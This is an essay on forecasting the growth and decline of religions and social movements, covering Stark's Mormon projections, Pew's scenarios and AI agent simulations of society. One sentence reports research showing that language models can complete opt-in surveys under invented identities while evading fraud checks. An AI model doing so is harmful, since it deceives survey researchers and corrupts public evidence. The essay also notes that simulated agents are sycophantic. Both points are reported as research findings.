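### From a thousand Christians to 34 million

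The most famous calculation of this kind looks backwards. In *The Rise of Christianity*, Stark assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and about 34 million in 350, which would be a little over half of the Roman Empire's 60 million people. He then worked out how fast the religion must have grown. The answer is 40% a decade, or about 3.4% a year:

1,000 × 1.4³¹ ≈ 34 million

Stark concluded that Christianity had not needed miraculous mass conversions to grow. The number of Christians had to rise by 40 percent each decade, which they could achieve by having children and converting friends and relatives.

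The calculation would have been useless as a forecast, even to someone in the year 40 who knew the growth rate to within ten percentage points. At 30% a decade, there would have been only 3.4 million Christians in 350, and at 50% there would have been 288 million, nearly five times the population of the empire. Stark could choose 40% because he knew roughly how many Christians there were by 350. He was less sure how many there were at the start, and if there were 10,000 in the year 40, a rate of 30% would have been enough to reach the same total.

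The rate also couldn't have lasted. Two more decades at 40% would have produced 66 million Christians, more than the empire's population. Long before that, sustaining the rate would have required far more converts each decade. If births exceeded deaths by enough to add 10% a decade, Christians would have needed 300 converts in the first decade and more than seven million in the last. A constant rate must eventually fail, but we can't tell when from this arithmetic.

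### Stark's Mormon forecast

Stark found growth of 40% a decade believable partly because the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the Mormons) had grown at a similar rate for a century. In 1984 he projected that the church would grow from 4.6 million members in 1980 to 64 million by 2080 if it grew by 30% a decade, or to 267 million if it grew by 50%. He thought it would soon be the first new world religion since Islam, as Stewart (2022) recalls in *The End of Growth?*.

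The first check went very well. In *So Far, So Good*, Stark (1996) reported that 1995 membership was almost a million above his highest projection. A later blog post, *Mid-1990's projections for 2020 revisited*, gives his intermediate figures, which appear below next to the church's counts.

| Year | 30% a decade | 50% a decade | Members reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 4.6 million | 4.6 million | 4.6 million |
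| 1995 | 6.9 million | 8.5 million | 9.4 million |
| 2020 | 13.2 million | 23.5 million | 16.7 million |
| 2080 | 64 million | 267 million | |

The church reported 17.5 million members at the end of 2024, which is still between the two paths, then at about 14.7 million and 27.6 million, after more than forty years. But the range is so wide that membership was unlikely to fall outside it early on, and membership is above the lower path only because it grew by about 60% a decade from 1980 to 1995. From 2009 to 2019 it grew by 1.6% a year, or 17% over the decade, far below the 30% needed to keep up with the lower path. If membership keeps growing at 1.6% a year, it will fall below that path in about 2042.

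Other forecasters did much worse. In 1996 Lowell Bennion and Lawrence Young projected between 36 million and 121 million members by 2020, so even their lower figure was more than twice the actual membership. They had noticed that growth in the early 1990s had dropped by at least half in every region except Africa, and wondered whether the drop was temporary or a new trend. They then used the average rate from those years as their lower limit.

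Their highest figure came from projecting each region separately rather than the whole church at once. Suppose a church has a million members in a region where it grows by 2% a year and another million where it grows by 10%. Its overall growth is 6%, and at that rate it would have 11.5 million members after thirty years. Projecting the regions separately gives 19.3 million, because the fast region soon accounts for nearly all the growth. If that region's 10% growth comes from a brief burst of success, projecting the regions separately makes the forecast worse.

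### Why the growth slowed, and who was counting

Some of the causes were visible when these forecasters were writing. The church added 20.6 to 24.1 children per 1,000 members each year in the 1970s but 5.7 in 2019, according to Stewart. Each missionary brought in seven to eight converts a year in the 1980s but about three and a half by the late 2010s. In 1996, two sociologists called the number of missionaries the best single predictor of conversions, but that relationship no longer holds.

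Stark had also expected the church to do well in modern, secular societies, where it would fill the gap left by older faiths. But its membership grew more slowly in richer, healthier and better educated countries. The Human Development Index, which combines those three conditions, accounted for about half of the variation in the church's growth between countries from 1997 to 2017.

Development can't be the whole explanation, because two rivals facing the same conditions did much better. In 2017 the Seventh-day Adventists baptised a record 1.27 million people, while Mormon growth fell to its lowest rate in eighty years. Stewart blames some of the difference on the Mormon church's own choices, including its dependence on full-time missionaries, though such mistakes are easier to identify once growth has slowed.

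The membership figures are also much higher than the number of people who take part. The church counts new members carefully but often doesn't notice when they drift away. If it loses track of someone, it can keep their record until they would be 110. Researchers compared its figures with censuses and surveys. For every 100 people on the rolls in the United States, they found about 90 who called themselves members, but elsewhere they found only 28. Stewart gives a comparison that puts average worldwide attendance below 5.3 million, less than a third of the official membership.

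This makes it harder to say whether Stark was right. In Latin America the church gained 2.8 million members between 1999 and 2018 but ended up with 109 fewer congregations. Worldwide, the number of congregations grew by about 26% a decade between 1981 and 2017. If congregations are a better guide to active membership than membership rolls, the church was already growing more slowly than in Stark's lower projection.

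### Births, deaths and departures

Demographers usually project each cause of change in a religion's size separately, rather than applying a single growth rate. They start with the number of people in each religion by age and sex. For each later period, they subtract people who die, emigrate or leave the religion, and add immigrants and converts. They use birth rates to estimate how many children the women in each age group will have, and usually assign those children their mother's religion. Then they move everyone up an age group and repeat the calculation.

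The share of people who leave a faith can matter as much as its birth rate. Suppose a faith has 100 members, and the 50 women among them average 2.6 children each, for a total of 130. If 20% of the children leave when they grow up, 104 remain and the faith grows slightly, but if 25% leave, about 98 remain and it shrinks.

Pew Research Center's *The Future of World Religions* (2015) applied the method to eight groups, including people with no religion, in 198 countries and territories. The researchers had data on switching (changing from one's childhood religion) for 70 of those countries, and assumed that recent patterns would continue. They did not forecast conversions in China because they had no reliable figures.

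Experts disagreed about both the starting point and the trends. According to Christianity Today, Pew projected 2.9 billion Christians by 2050, while the Center for the Study of Global Christianity, at an American seminary, projected more than 3.3 billion.

Ten years later, *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues, 2025) gave Pew's new count. The table compares it with the old projection.

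| Share of population | Projected change, 2010 to 2050 | Estimated change, 2010 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims, world | 23% to 30% | 23.9% to 25.6% |
| Christians, world | 31% to 31% | 30.6% to 28.8% |
| No religion, world | 16% to 13% | 23.3% to 24.2% |
| Christians, United States | 78% to 66% | 78.3% to 64.0% |
| No religion, United States | 16% to 26% | 16.5% to 29.7% |

Pew's projection for Muslims is roughly on course. Muslims are young, have more children than other groups and rarely change religion, so their growth depends mainly on births. The projections for Christians and people with no religion depend much more on switching, and both have been wrong. For every 100 adults under 55 who were raised Christian, about 17 had left the faith and 5.5 others had joined it. Pew expected the share of people with no religion to fall because they are older on average and have fewer children,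 but enough people left Christianity to make it rise.

The world figures for people with no religion start at different levels because Pew changed how it counts religion in China. It previously counted as religious many people who took part in religious practices or believed in Buddha. It now counts only those who say they have a religion, which raised its estimate of the share of Chinese people without one in 2010 from 52% to 87%. This reclassified nearly half a billion people. The figures still show the direction of change since 2010, because Hackett and colleagues used the same definition for both years.

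The American figures are a cleaner test because the old and new estimates for 2010 almost match. By 2020 the Christian share had already fallen below the level projected for 2050. A change in survey methods may explain some of that 14-point fall. The General Social Survey, a long-running American study, moved mostly from face-to-face interviews to online forms during the pandemic, and its Christian share dropped from 72% in 2018 to 64% in 2021. But even if the change in methods caused eight points of the fall, the remaining six would be twice the three points Pew had projected per decade.

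Pew had also expected Christians to become a minority in eight more countries by 2050. They were already a minority in five of them by 2020: Australia, Britain, France, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The revised figures suggest that Christians were already a minority in the Netherlands and New Zealand in 2010, so the projection started from inaccurate figures for those two countries.

### Four American futures

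Pew Research Center's *Modeling the Future of Religion in America* (2022) gave more weight to the uncertainty about switching by presenting four main scenarios instead of one projection. The scenarios differ mostly in how many people change their religious affiliation between the ages of 15 and 29. All four start in 2020 with 64% of Americans Christian and 30% without a religion.

| Scenario | Christian in 2070 | No religion in 2070 |
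|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes religion | 54% | 34% |
| Switching stays at recent rates | 46% | 41% |
| More leave, but about half of those raised Christian always stay | 39% | 48% |
| More leave, with no limit | 35% | 52% |

"Recent rates" means that 31% of people who grow up Christian leave religion by age 30, while 21% of those who grow up without a religion become Christian. The first scenario, in which nobody changes religion, is unrealistic, but it shows that the Christian share would fall by ten points just because Christians are older than other Americans. The nineteen-point gap between the highest and lowest outcomes depends on switching.

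The Pew researchers said that their four scenarios were not predictions, but that the third seemed to fit recent patterns best. None of the four included a rise in the number of people becoming Christian.

The decline then paused. Smith, Rotolo and Cooperman (2026) found in *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults* that American religion had remained stable since 2020, and found no clear evidence that any generation they could track had become more religious. Pew Research Center's *Religious affiliation* reports that 28% of adults had no religion in the first half of 2026.

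Six years of stability in the Christian share is too short a period to rule out much. If switching had stayed at recent rates, the share would have fallen by only about two points in that time, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between surveys. The scenario that Pew considered most plausible in 2022 implied a fall of three or four points, so the pause is stronger evidence against it. Still, Pew's 2015 projection showed far too slow a decline for the decade before 2020, and the decline in its 2022 scenario has so far been too fast. In both cases, the rate of switching changed soon after the period used to estimate it.

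### Theories of decline

A demographic projection doesn't explain why people leave a religion. A theory that explained this might show when the rate of leaving will change, and several researchers have tried to build one.

The simplest is a model that the mathematicians Daniel Abrams, Haley Yaple and Richard Wiener published in 2011. Let x be the share of people with no religion, and u the attractiveness of having none, on a scale from 0 to 1. In its basic version,

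dx/dt = c x (1 − x)(2u − 1)

where c sets the speed. People are more likely to join a group if it is larger or more attractive. If u is above 0.5, the odds that a person has no religion multiply by the same factor in every period. For example, if 10% have no religion and the odds double every twenty years, the share rises to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and 78% over the next century.

Abrams and colleagues fitted the model to census data from nine countries and predicted that religious affiliation would move towards extinction in all of them. Hackett and colleagues' figures provide a rough check. Between 2010 and 2020, the share of people with no religion rose by at least five percentage points in eight of the nine countries. The exception was the Czech Republic, where people with no religion were already a majority.

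That is a respectable result for such a short equation, but extending the earlier trend in a straight line would have done about as well. The prediction of extinction comes from the form of the equation, in which one group always ends up with everybody unless u is exactly 0.5. The model also leaves out births and the core of devout families who raise devout children. Pew limited the decline in one of its scenarios to account for such a core.

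Agent-based models can simulate people who differ from one another. Ross Gore, LeRon Shults, Wesley Wildman and a colleague published one in 2018 in which simulated people have different levels of education, religious practice and "existential security" (how far their society protects them from poverty and other dangers). These agents follow fixed rules and don't use language models. They influence each other and mix mostly with others of similar education. For the countries and periods studied, the model forecast changes in religiosity more accurately than two alternative methods, largely because of this sorting by education. However, the researchers tested it on changes that had already happened, and builders can adjust a model with this many parts in many ways to fit past data.

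A later simulation by Wildman, Shults and colleagues led to nearly the opposite conclusion from Abrams's. In the simulation, large secular populations appeared only under special conditions, and small disruptions could return them to religion. Russia offers some support for this, since many more Russians identified as Orthodox after the Soviet Union fell. But the share of Russians with no religion grew by at least five percentage points in the 2010s. The two models' predictions would differ most for a rich secular country that went through a long war or economic collapse, and there are very few such cases to test them on.

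Jörg Stolz, Nan Dirk de Graaf and colleagues (2025) made a more modest claim, about the order of events. They compared younger and older adults in 111 countries and territories and proposed that religion declines in three stages. Younger generations first attend services less, then consider religion less important in their own lives, and only later stop calling themselves members of a religion.

This sequence is useful to forecasters because falling attendance can give early warning of a fall in affiliation. A country where nearly everyone still claims a religion, but young people rarely attend services, may be further into religious decline than its census suggests. The official Mormon figures could mislead in a similar way. But forecasters can't tell from the sequence when each stage will happen, and it doesn't fit everywhere. Several post-communist countries and Israel are among the exceptions.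 Researchers who compare age groups at a single point in time can also mistake the effects of getting older for a change between generations.

### Britain's "Quiet Revival"

All these methods depend on researchers knowing what is happening now. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a British Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*. The report drew on surveys by the polling company YouGov, in which the share of people aged 18 to 34 in England and Wales who were regular churchgoing Christians more than tripled between 2018 and 2024. Newspapers and broadcasters covered the report widely.

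The polls that appeared to show a revival were all "opt-in" surveys, in which people sign up to answer questions, often for money. They included a separate YouGov series, in which reported belief in God among British adults aged 18 to 24 rose from 16% in 2021 to 45% in January 2025. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* compared these polls with surveys that choose people at random, and found no revival in the random surveys.

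In the Labour Force Survey, which covers more than 50,000 people in a typical quarter, the share of adults under 35 who called themselves Christian fell from 37% in early 2018 to 28% in the summer of 2025. In the British Social Attitudes survey, the share of that age group who were Christian and went to church at least monthly was 8% in 2018 and 6% in 2024. With only about 3,000 respondents, the second survey can rule out a tripling but can't distinguish a small fall from no change.

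A few dishonest respondents can greatly inflate a survey's estimate of a rare behaviour. If 6% of young people really go to church, but one in ten respondents clicks "yes" to everything to finish quickly, the survey will show attendance of about 15%. If there had been hardly any such respondents six years earlier, attendance would seem to have more than doubled. The problem is worst among the young. In one opt-in survey, 12% of young adults claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, compared with 1% of people aged 65 and over.

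Language models could make this harder to detect. The political scientist Sean Westwood has shown that they can easily take opt-in surveys under several invented identities and evade the usual fraud checks.

YouGov acknowledged in March 2026 that its data were flawed, and the Bible Society retracted the report on the 26th. NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026) attributes the flaw to fraudulent responses and presents newer results from the British Social Attitudes survey. About 4% of adults under 35 attended a Christian service every week in autumn 2025, in line with every year since 2017. Among people aged 70 and over, weekly attendance had fallen from 18% to 9%. A vicar who saw a younger congregation could therefore have mistaken the loss of older worshippers for a return of the young.

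For eleven months, anyone forecasting British religion from the best-known evidence would have started with a trend that didn't exist. Checking several polls would not have helped much, because they shared the same weakness. The news would have been a worse guide. In December 2025 the political scientist John Curtice published a briefing that contradicted the claim of a revival. No media outlet covered it in the following three weeks, while new stories kept citing the original claim. An AI forecaster that weighed the evidence by counting articles would also have concluded that the revival was real.

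### Why new religions are hardest

Births and ageing are easier to project because nearly everyone who will be over 25 in 2050 is alive today, and demographers know how many of them there are. Birth rates can change, but the changes take a long time to affect the size of the population. In the early 1990s, Chinese women began having too few children to replace the population, but it didn't start to shrink until about thirty years later.

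Conversion has no such delay. Young adults do most of the switching, so a new generation can change the conversion rate within a few years. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans with no religion rose from 5% in 1972 to 9% in 1993. Extending that two-decade trend would have given forecasts of about 10% for 1998 and 14% for 2021, but the survey found 14% and 29%.

Migration is also hard to project because a government can change it with a single law. In all four of Pew's scenarios for the United States, non-Christian religions double their share of the population to 12% or 13% by 2070 despite different assumptions about religious switching, but only because every scenario assumes the same immigration.

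A new religion depends almost entirely on conversion, and there is hardly any data on it. Pew Research Center didn't make separate projections even for Judaism or Islam in its American scenarios, because its surveys reached too few of their members to measure switching reliably. For a faith with 0.1% of the population, a survey of 15,000 people would include about 15 members on average, but could include 8 or 23 by chance. A faith that began five years ago also has no adults who grew up in it, so nobody can measure how many of its children will stay.

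The few new religions with long records are the ones that survived. Stark had about 150 years of Mormon growth data when he made his projection, and growth still slowed soon after he first checked it. A forecaster in 1830 would have had no growth record, only a church with six founding members among many competing sects.

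## Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

Some researchers hope to make up for the shortage of comparable past movements by building artificial societies, starting a movement in them hundreds of times and counting how often it grows. Experimenters have done this with real people only for small choices, such as which song to download.

### How to build a society

A simulated population is a set of artificial agents that stand in for real people. In older versions, every agent follows a rule written by the researcher. One common rule gives each agent an attitude between −1 (strongly against a cause) and 1 (strongly in favour). When an agent hears an opinion within a set distance of its own, it moves part of the way towards it, and it ignores opinions further away. If that distance is 0.5 and agents move a fifth of the way, an agent at 0.2 that hears 0.6 moves to 0.28, but one that hears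 1 stays at 0.2. The agent-based models of religion also used fixed rules. Such models need little computing power, and anyone can check why an agent changed its mind, but somebody has to turn every event into a number first.

A language-model agent can read about a massacre or a tax rise and write a response in character. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes an early example, a town of 25 agents who told each other about a party, though seven of those invited didn't attend.

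Mou, Wei and Huang (2024), in *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change*, applied the idea to social movements on Twitter. They wrote each agent's profile from a real user's biography and old tweets, including details such as political leaning and how often the person posted. They connected the agents using the users' real follower links. Each agent also had a memory of past tweets and recent events, from which the software selected the most relevant entries.

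In each round of the simulation, the language model received an agent's profile and memories, the news, and the latest tweets from accounts the agent followed. It then chose whether to post, retweet, reply, like or do nothing. New posts appeared in followers' feeds in the next round. Other software scored the posts for attitude, and Mou and colleagues measured how the average attitude changed over 14 rounds. To save money, they used the language model for only 300 influential or active users and fixed rules for the other 700.

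### Imitating one person

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that a language model can imitate a particular person. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The researchers gave a language model one participant's transcript at a time and had it answer survey questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that, in the original version of the study, the model's answers matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants' two sets of answers matched each other.

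The team has since rerun the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often different methods matched people's first answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Give everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model with age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
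| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview agents now score 87% on the scale that produced the 85% figure, but that scale makes any method look good, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%. A fairer summary is that the interview closes about half of the gap between that crude guess and the consistency of a person's own answers. Basic demographic facts, which many simulations rely on, close almost none of it.

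### Predicting how people react

To simulate a movement, a model also has to predict how people respond to something new, such as a speech or an arrest. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer as a sample of Americans who had seen one message or another, and took the difference between the two sets of answers as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, and at 0.90 for unpublished studies, which the model could not have read. They were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

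However, a high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted effects are the right size. If three speeches really raise support for a protest by 1, 2 and 3 points, predictions of 5, 10 and 15 correlate perfectly with the real effects but are five times too large. When Park and colleagues simulated five published experiments, the correlation was 0.92, but even their best-informed agents typically exaggerated the effects about fivefold.

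Other replications were more mixed. *The AI interviewer* reports that in 154 psychology experiments, GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on another factor, as when a speech inspires the young but puts off the old, and interactions are common in movements. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that GPT-4 also predicted about 78% of outcomes in published field experiments, but did worse on studies of gender and of non-Western countries. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues improved models' predictions for studies they had not seen by training the models on 2.9 million responses from past experiments.

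One of the strongest results comes from asking models for forecasts directly, without simulating any people. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans for economics experiments and asked how large the effects would be. The results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, equivalent to less than one point on an IQ test. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Its forecasts were only slightly too large on average.

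Vivalt and Park used different experiments and different models, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, anyone who builds a society of agents should check whether the same model would do better if asked directly.

### When agents meet

Movements also depend on how people influence each other, and the evidence that AI can simulate this is weaker. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeated three foreign-policy experiments with groups of GPT-4o agents that decided either as equals or as advisers to a leader. In five of six comparisons, the simulated groups reacted in the same direction as human groups. Chance alone would produce at least five matches 11% of the time, and the human results had been public since 2022, so they may have been in the model's training data.

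In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve models in games with well-known human results. In one, four players each receive 20 points a round and choose how much to put into a shared pot. People usually give about half at first and about 15% ten rounds later. Eight of eleven models were close to the human level in the first round, but none was close in the last. Seven gave more at the end than at the start, and one gave less. A simple rule-based agent that contributes if others do reproduced the human decline.

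Bin Tareaf also ran the naming game that Centola used to study tipping points. The committed minority needed to overturn a name ranged from 20% to more than 40% of the group, depending on the model, compared with about 25% for people. In another game, swapping the order of the two options lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

All twelve models ran on a single consumer graphics card, so they were far weaker than the best models of 2026. The newest models may do better, but the result shows that a good match on survey answers isn't enough, because a simulated society can match the real one at the start and then develop in the wrong direction.

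### Simulated movements

Mou and colleagues tried to simulate how opinion changed on Twitter during #MeToo, after the US Supreme Court overturned the abortion ruling Roe v. Wade, and after the murder of George Floyd. They tuned the simulation's rules on one event or week in each movement and tested the simulation on another.

Adding language-model agents to rule-based simulations brought the simulated trend closer to the real one in all 15 comparisons. The correlation between the two trends ranged from −0.24 to 0.76, depending on the movement and the rules. The agents ran on a version of GPT-3.5 with training data up to September 2021, which covers #MeToo and the Floyd protests but not the Roe ruling of 2022. The best result was for Roe, so the model's memory of events can't fully explain the results. But one set of rules reached a correlation of 0.73 for Roe without any language model, so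 the agents added very little in that case.

Individual agents matched the real users' stances 90% to 97% of the time, but this overstates how well they distinguished between stances. For #MeToo, the F1 score, averaged over supportive, neutral and opposed posts, was 0.34. A program that gave everyone the same stance and was right 97% of the time would score 0.33.

The choice of users is a more serious problem for forecasting. Mou and colleagues chose people who were already tweeting about the movement, so the simulation can't show how many others would join. The 700 ordinary users also had no influence on the 300 prominent ones, so a movement that spread from one unknown person to the next, like Granovetter's riot, could never reach the prominent users.

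Larger platforms have mostly been tested on things other than movements. AgentSociety, released in 2025, simulated a universal basic income among more than 10,000 agents. Real trials of basic income had been in the news for years, so a model could reproduce their findings from its training data. Basic income is also a government programme, whereas people have to start a movement themselves. *Multilingual Agent-Based World Modeling for Social Science* (2025) compared simulated opinion in many countries with real surveys and found a partial match. The comparison left out news and contact between countries, so it tested the simulated society's starting point but not how the society changes.

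### Predicting the next day's beliefs

A "social world model" predicts how a society will change after an event. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that such a model must keep people's goals, beliefs and relationships consistent, no matter how the conversation varies. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*, modeled collective belief instead of individual people. They measured it by prices on two prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, and trained a small language model to predict the next day's price from recent prices and news.

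This was a cleaner test than most because it used prices from November 2025 onwards, months after the underlying model was released. When news seemed to explain a price change, the system correctly predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay level 85% of the time on Kalshi and 69% on Polymarket. GPT-5.5 was right 71% and 53% of the time, respectively.

But Yu and colleagues identified those cases with a model that was given the next day's price, so a forecaster wouldn't know in advance which days they were. Across all the test cases, accuracy fell to 59% and 54%. A standard time-series model that used no news also got 59% on Polymarket. The prices show what traders believe, which could be very different from what a congregation or a crowd believes.

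### DARPA's two tests

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran two programmes that tested predictions against outcomes the researchers could not see. In one, SocialSim, teams received 30 months of records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had to simulate the following months (*Massive Multi-Agent Data-Driven Simulations of the GitHub Ecosystem*, 2019). Simple agents based on each user's past habits did well. A challenge in December 2018 also covered Reddit and Twitter (Garibay, Oghaz and colleagues, *Deep Agent*, 2020).

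This was a fair test of forecasting, but it mostly covered everyday activity, so we can infer little from it about months when people stop behaving as usual.

In the other programme, Ground Truth, four teams built artificial worlds simulating city life, finance, disasters and international conflict, with rules that only they knew. Other teams collected data and ran experiments in these worlds, as social scientists would, and tried to work out the rules and predict what would happen next.

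*What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) reports that the two main research teams never found more than 27% of the causal links in a simulated world. Between 4% and 75% of their predictions fell within an acceptable range, with a median of 25%. Collecting more data made no measurable difference to the predictions. The teams did better at recommending policies to reach a goal, with 25% to 100% of their answers acceptable.

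The low scores are sobering because these worlds were far simpler than a real country and the teams could experiment on them freely. They show that being able to experiment on a simulation doesn't guarantee understanding it. The programme predates current AI, so the scores don't show what current AI could do, and the finding about data is tentative because there were so few teams and worlds.

### Too alike and too agreeable

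In Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*, the researcher Jacy Anthis lists common complaints about simulated people, including that their answers vary too little and tend to be sycophantic. Park and colleagues found that the spread of answers was 30% smaller than among real people when the agents were given only demographic facts, and 13% smaller when they were given interviews and surveys. The agents' opinions also matched their politics too closely. Newer models don't necessarily give more varied answers, since the older GPT-4o reduced the spread very little.

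Even a 13% error could reverse a forecast. In Granovetter's model with a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds, the whole crowd riots only if the standard deviation is above about 12.2. If the real figure were 13 and a simulation understated it by 13%, the simulated crowd would have a standard deviation of 11.3 and its riot would stay tiny. Researchers often don't check for this. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 simulation papers and found that 14 compared their averages with human data, but only nine compared the variation.

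Agents also tend to agree too easily. Mou's agents rarely wrote anything unsupportive, and Mou and colleagues warn that language models are more polite than real Twitter users. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) notes that long simulations can make all the agents behave alike. A movement in such a simulation would meet too little resistance, or would never start because nobody was angry enough.

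Evidence that simulations misrepresent minorities is mixed. In Park's study, accuracy differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points between racial groups, and hardly at all between men and women. But those groups are large, and the result may not hold for small sects. A sect with 0.1% of the population would have about one member among the study's 1,052 Americans. All the interviews were also in English.

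Hidden preferences are harder to simulate. An agent built from an interview draws on what the person was willing to say, which under a dictatorship may be what Kuran calls the public preference. Even in the United States, interviews didn't help Park and colleagues predict how people would play economic games for real money. The best-informed agents were no more accurate than guessing that everyone would make the average choice. Interviews that reveal so little about decisions over a few dollars may reveal even less about whether someone would face the police.

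Errors also build up over rounds. Suppose a real movement with 100 supporters grows by 5% a round, but the simulated one grows by 10%. After 20 rounds, the real movement has 265 supporters and the simulated one has 673. After 50 rounds, they have about 1,150 and 11,700. Adding more agents doesn't fix this, because they all run on the same model and share its mistakes.

### Mapping a range of outcomes

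Defenders of simulation can reply that a researcher could run the same society 1,000 times and report how often the movement dies out, stays small or takes over, rather than predict a single future. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) recommends reporting the whole distribution of outcomes instead of a few chosen runs. That would suit movements well, since the experiments on songs and political opinions showed that similar groups can reach very different outcomes.

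The reply is good in principle, but the range also has to be right. In one of Bin Tareaf's games, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and people do so 20% to 50% of the time. Five of the twelve models cooperated in nearly every round of every run, and another never cooperated. Running any of these six models 1,000 times would produce a very narrow range that falls outside the human one. Combining all twelve would give a range from 0% to 100%, which includes the right answer but rules nothing out.

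Small changes in wording can also matter. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) notes that a model may respond differently to a count, a percentage and a story about a named person, even when all three express the same fact. In a threshold model, an agent's threshold could therefore depend on how the researcher describes the size of the crowd. To map the range of outcomes, a researcher would have to vary the wording and the model as well as the random numbers. Mou and colleagues averaged only three runs for each result, which is too few to map that range even with the wording and model fixed.

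### What a fair test would need

Old movements are poor test cases because language models were trained on accounts of how they ended. Bin Tareaf shows one way to detect whether a model is repeating its training data. He used a bargaining game in which people usually reject offers below about a third of the total. He changed the payoffs so that players would receive 40 points out of 100 for refusing, which made it sensible to reject any lower offer. Only one of the twelve models consistently did so. Another kept to roughly the usual human cutoff, as if repeating the published result.

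Nobody can change the payoffs of a real revolution, so a fair test must use movements whose outcome is still unknown. Researchers would need a rule for choosing them, such as every protest that draws 1,000 people, so that the sample includes the many that will fizzle out. They would simulate people who might join as well as those who already had. Before starting, they would publish the model, the instructions, the number of runs and the question, such as whether protests will reach five more cities within a month.

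They would then score the simulation's probabilities against those from three cheaper methods: assuming that recent growth will continue, running a rule-based model, and asking the same language model for a forecast without simulating anyone. The last comparison matters most because if the direct forecast is just as accurate, simulating thousands of agents has only added expense.

Even a large test might not quickly show which method is better. Suppose the simulation and the direct forecast disagree on 25 of 100 movements, and the simulation is right on 15 of those. If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would still do at least that well 21% of the time.

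## Does forecasting a movement give power to steer it?

Organisers, police and foreign governments want to know in advance which protests will grow, and most also want to influence which ones do. Some people therefore fear that better forecasts will let whoever owns them start, stop or redirect movements. Others think forecasts of human behaviour are self-defeating, because people can read them and act differently.

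### When the crowd reads the forecast

The economist Oskar Morgenstern made the second argument in 1928. He thought nobody could reliably forecast an economy, because an authoritative published forecast would change what people did, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023).

A private forecast can't change the outcome, because the people concerned never hear it. Could a public forecast change the outcome and still come true? The best-known answers came in 1954, when Grunberg and Modigliani considered the question for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon considered it for elections in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*.

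Suppose a forecaster announces that a share f of a town's residents will join a march, and the announcement affects how many do:

turnout = 0.2 + 0.5f

If she announces 20%, 30% turn up, and if she announces 60%, 50% do. Only a forecast of 40% comes true, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. She could find that number by trial and error. If the march is held every year, she can start with a forecast of 20% and then announce the previous year's turnout each time. Turnout will be 30%, then 35%, then 37.5%, gradually approaching 40%.

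A self-confirming forecast always exists if turnout responds to the forecast without any jumps. On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and turnout up the side, both running from 0% to 100%, the response is an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right. That curve must somewhere meet the diagonal line where turnout equals the forecast.

The forecaster in this example has some influence but can't easily abuse it. She could announce 80% turnout to draw a bigger crowd to the march, but only 60% would come, and fewer people would believe her next time.

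Now suppose that turnout is 10% if the forecast is below 30%, and 70% otherwise. Forecasts of 10% and 70% would both come true, so the forecaster can choose between a small march and a huge one and keep a perfect record either way. This is much like Kuran's tipping point, except that here a published forecast sets everyone's expectations.

A forecaster can steer a movement only while people believe her. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run, and "hermits", who do the opposite, as drivers do when they avoid a road they expect to be jammed. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, she can make a correct public forecast even when no correct private forecast is possible, because people bring about the outcome by acting on her announcement.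 Her main obstacle is credibility, since a forecast can reach a whole country, as in a dictator's newspaper, and still convince hardly anyone.

Sometimes no public forecast can be correct, because people react to it. Suppose 70% of people march when the forecast is below 30%, because they think the march needs them, and 10% march otherwise. Then every forecast is wrong. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that most self-defeating forecasts of social events have at least one correct version. But *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites critics who think people's reactions are rarely as smooth as the proof of this claim requires. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved model economies, a correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

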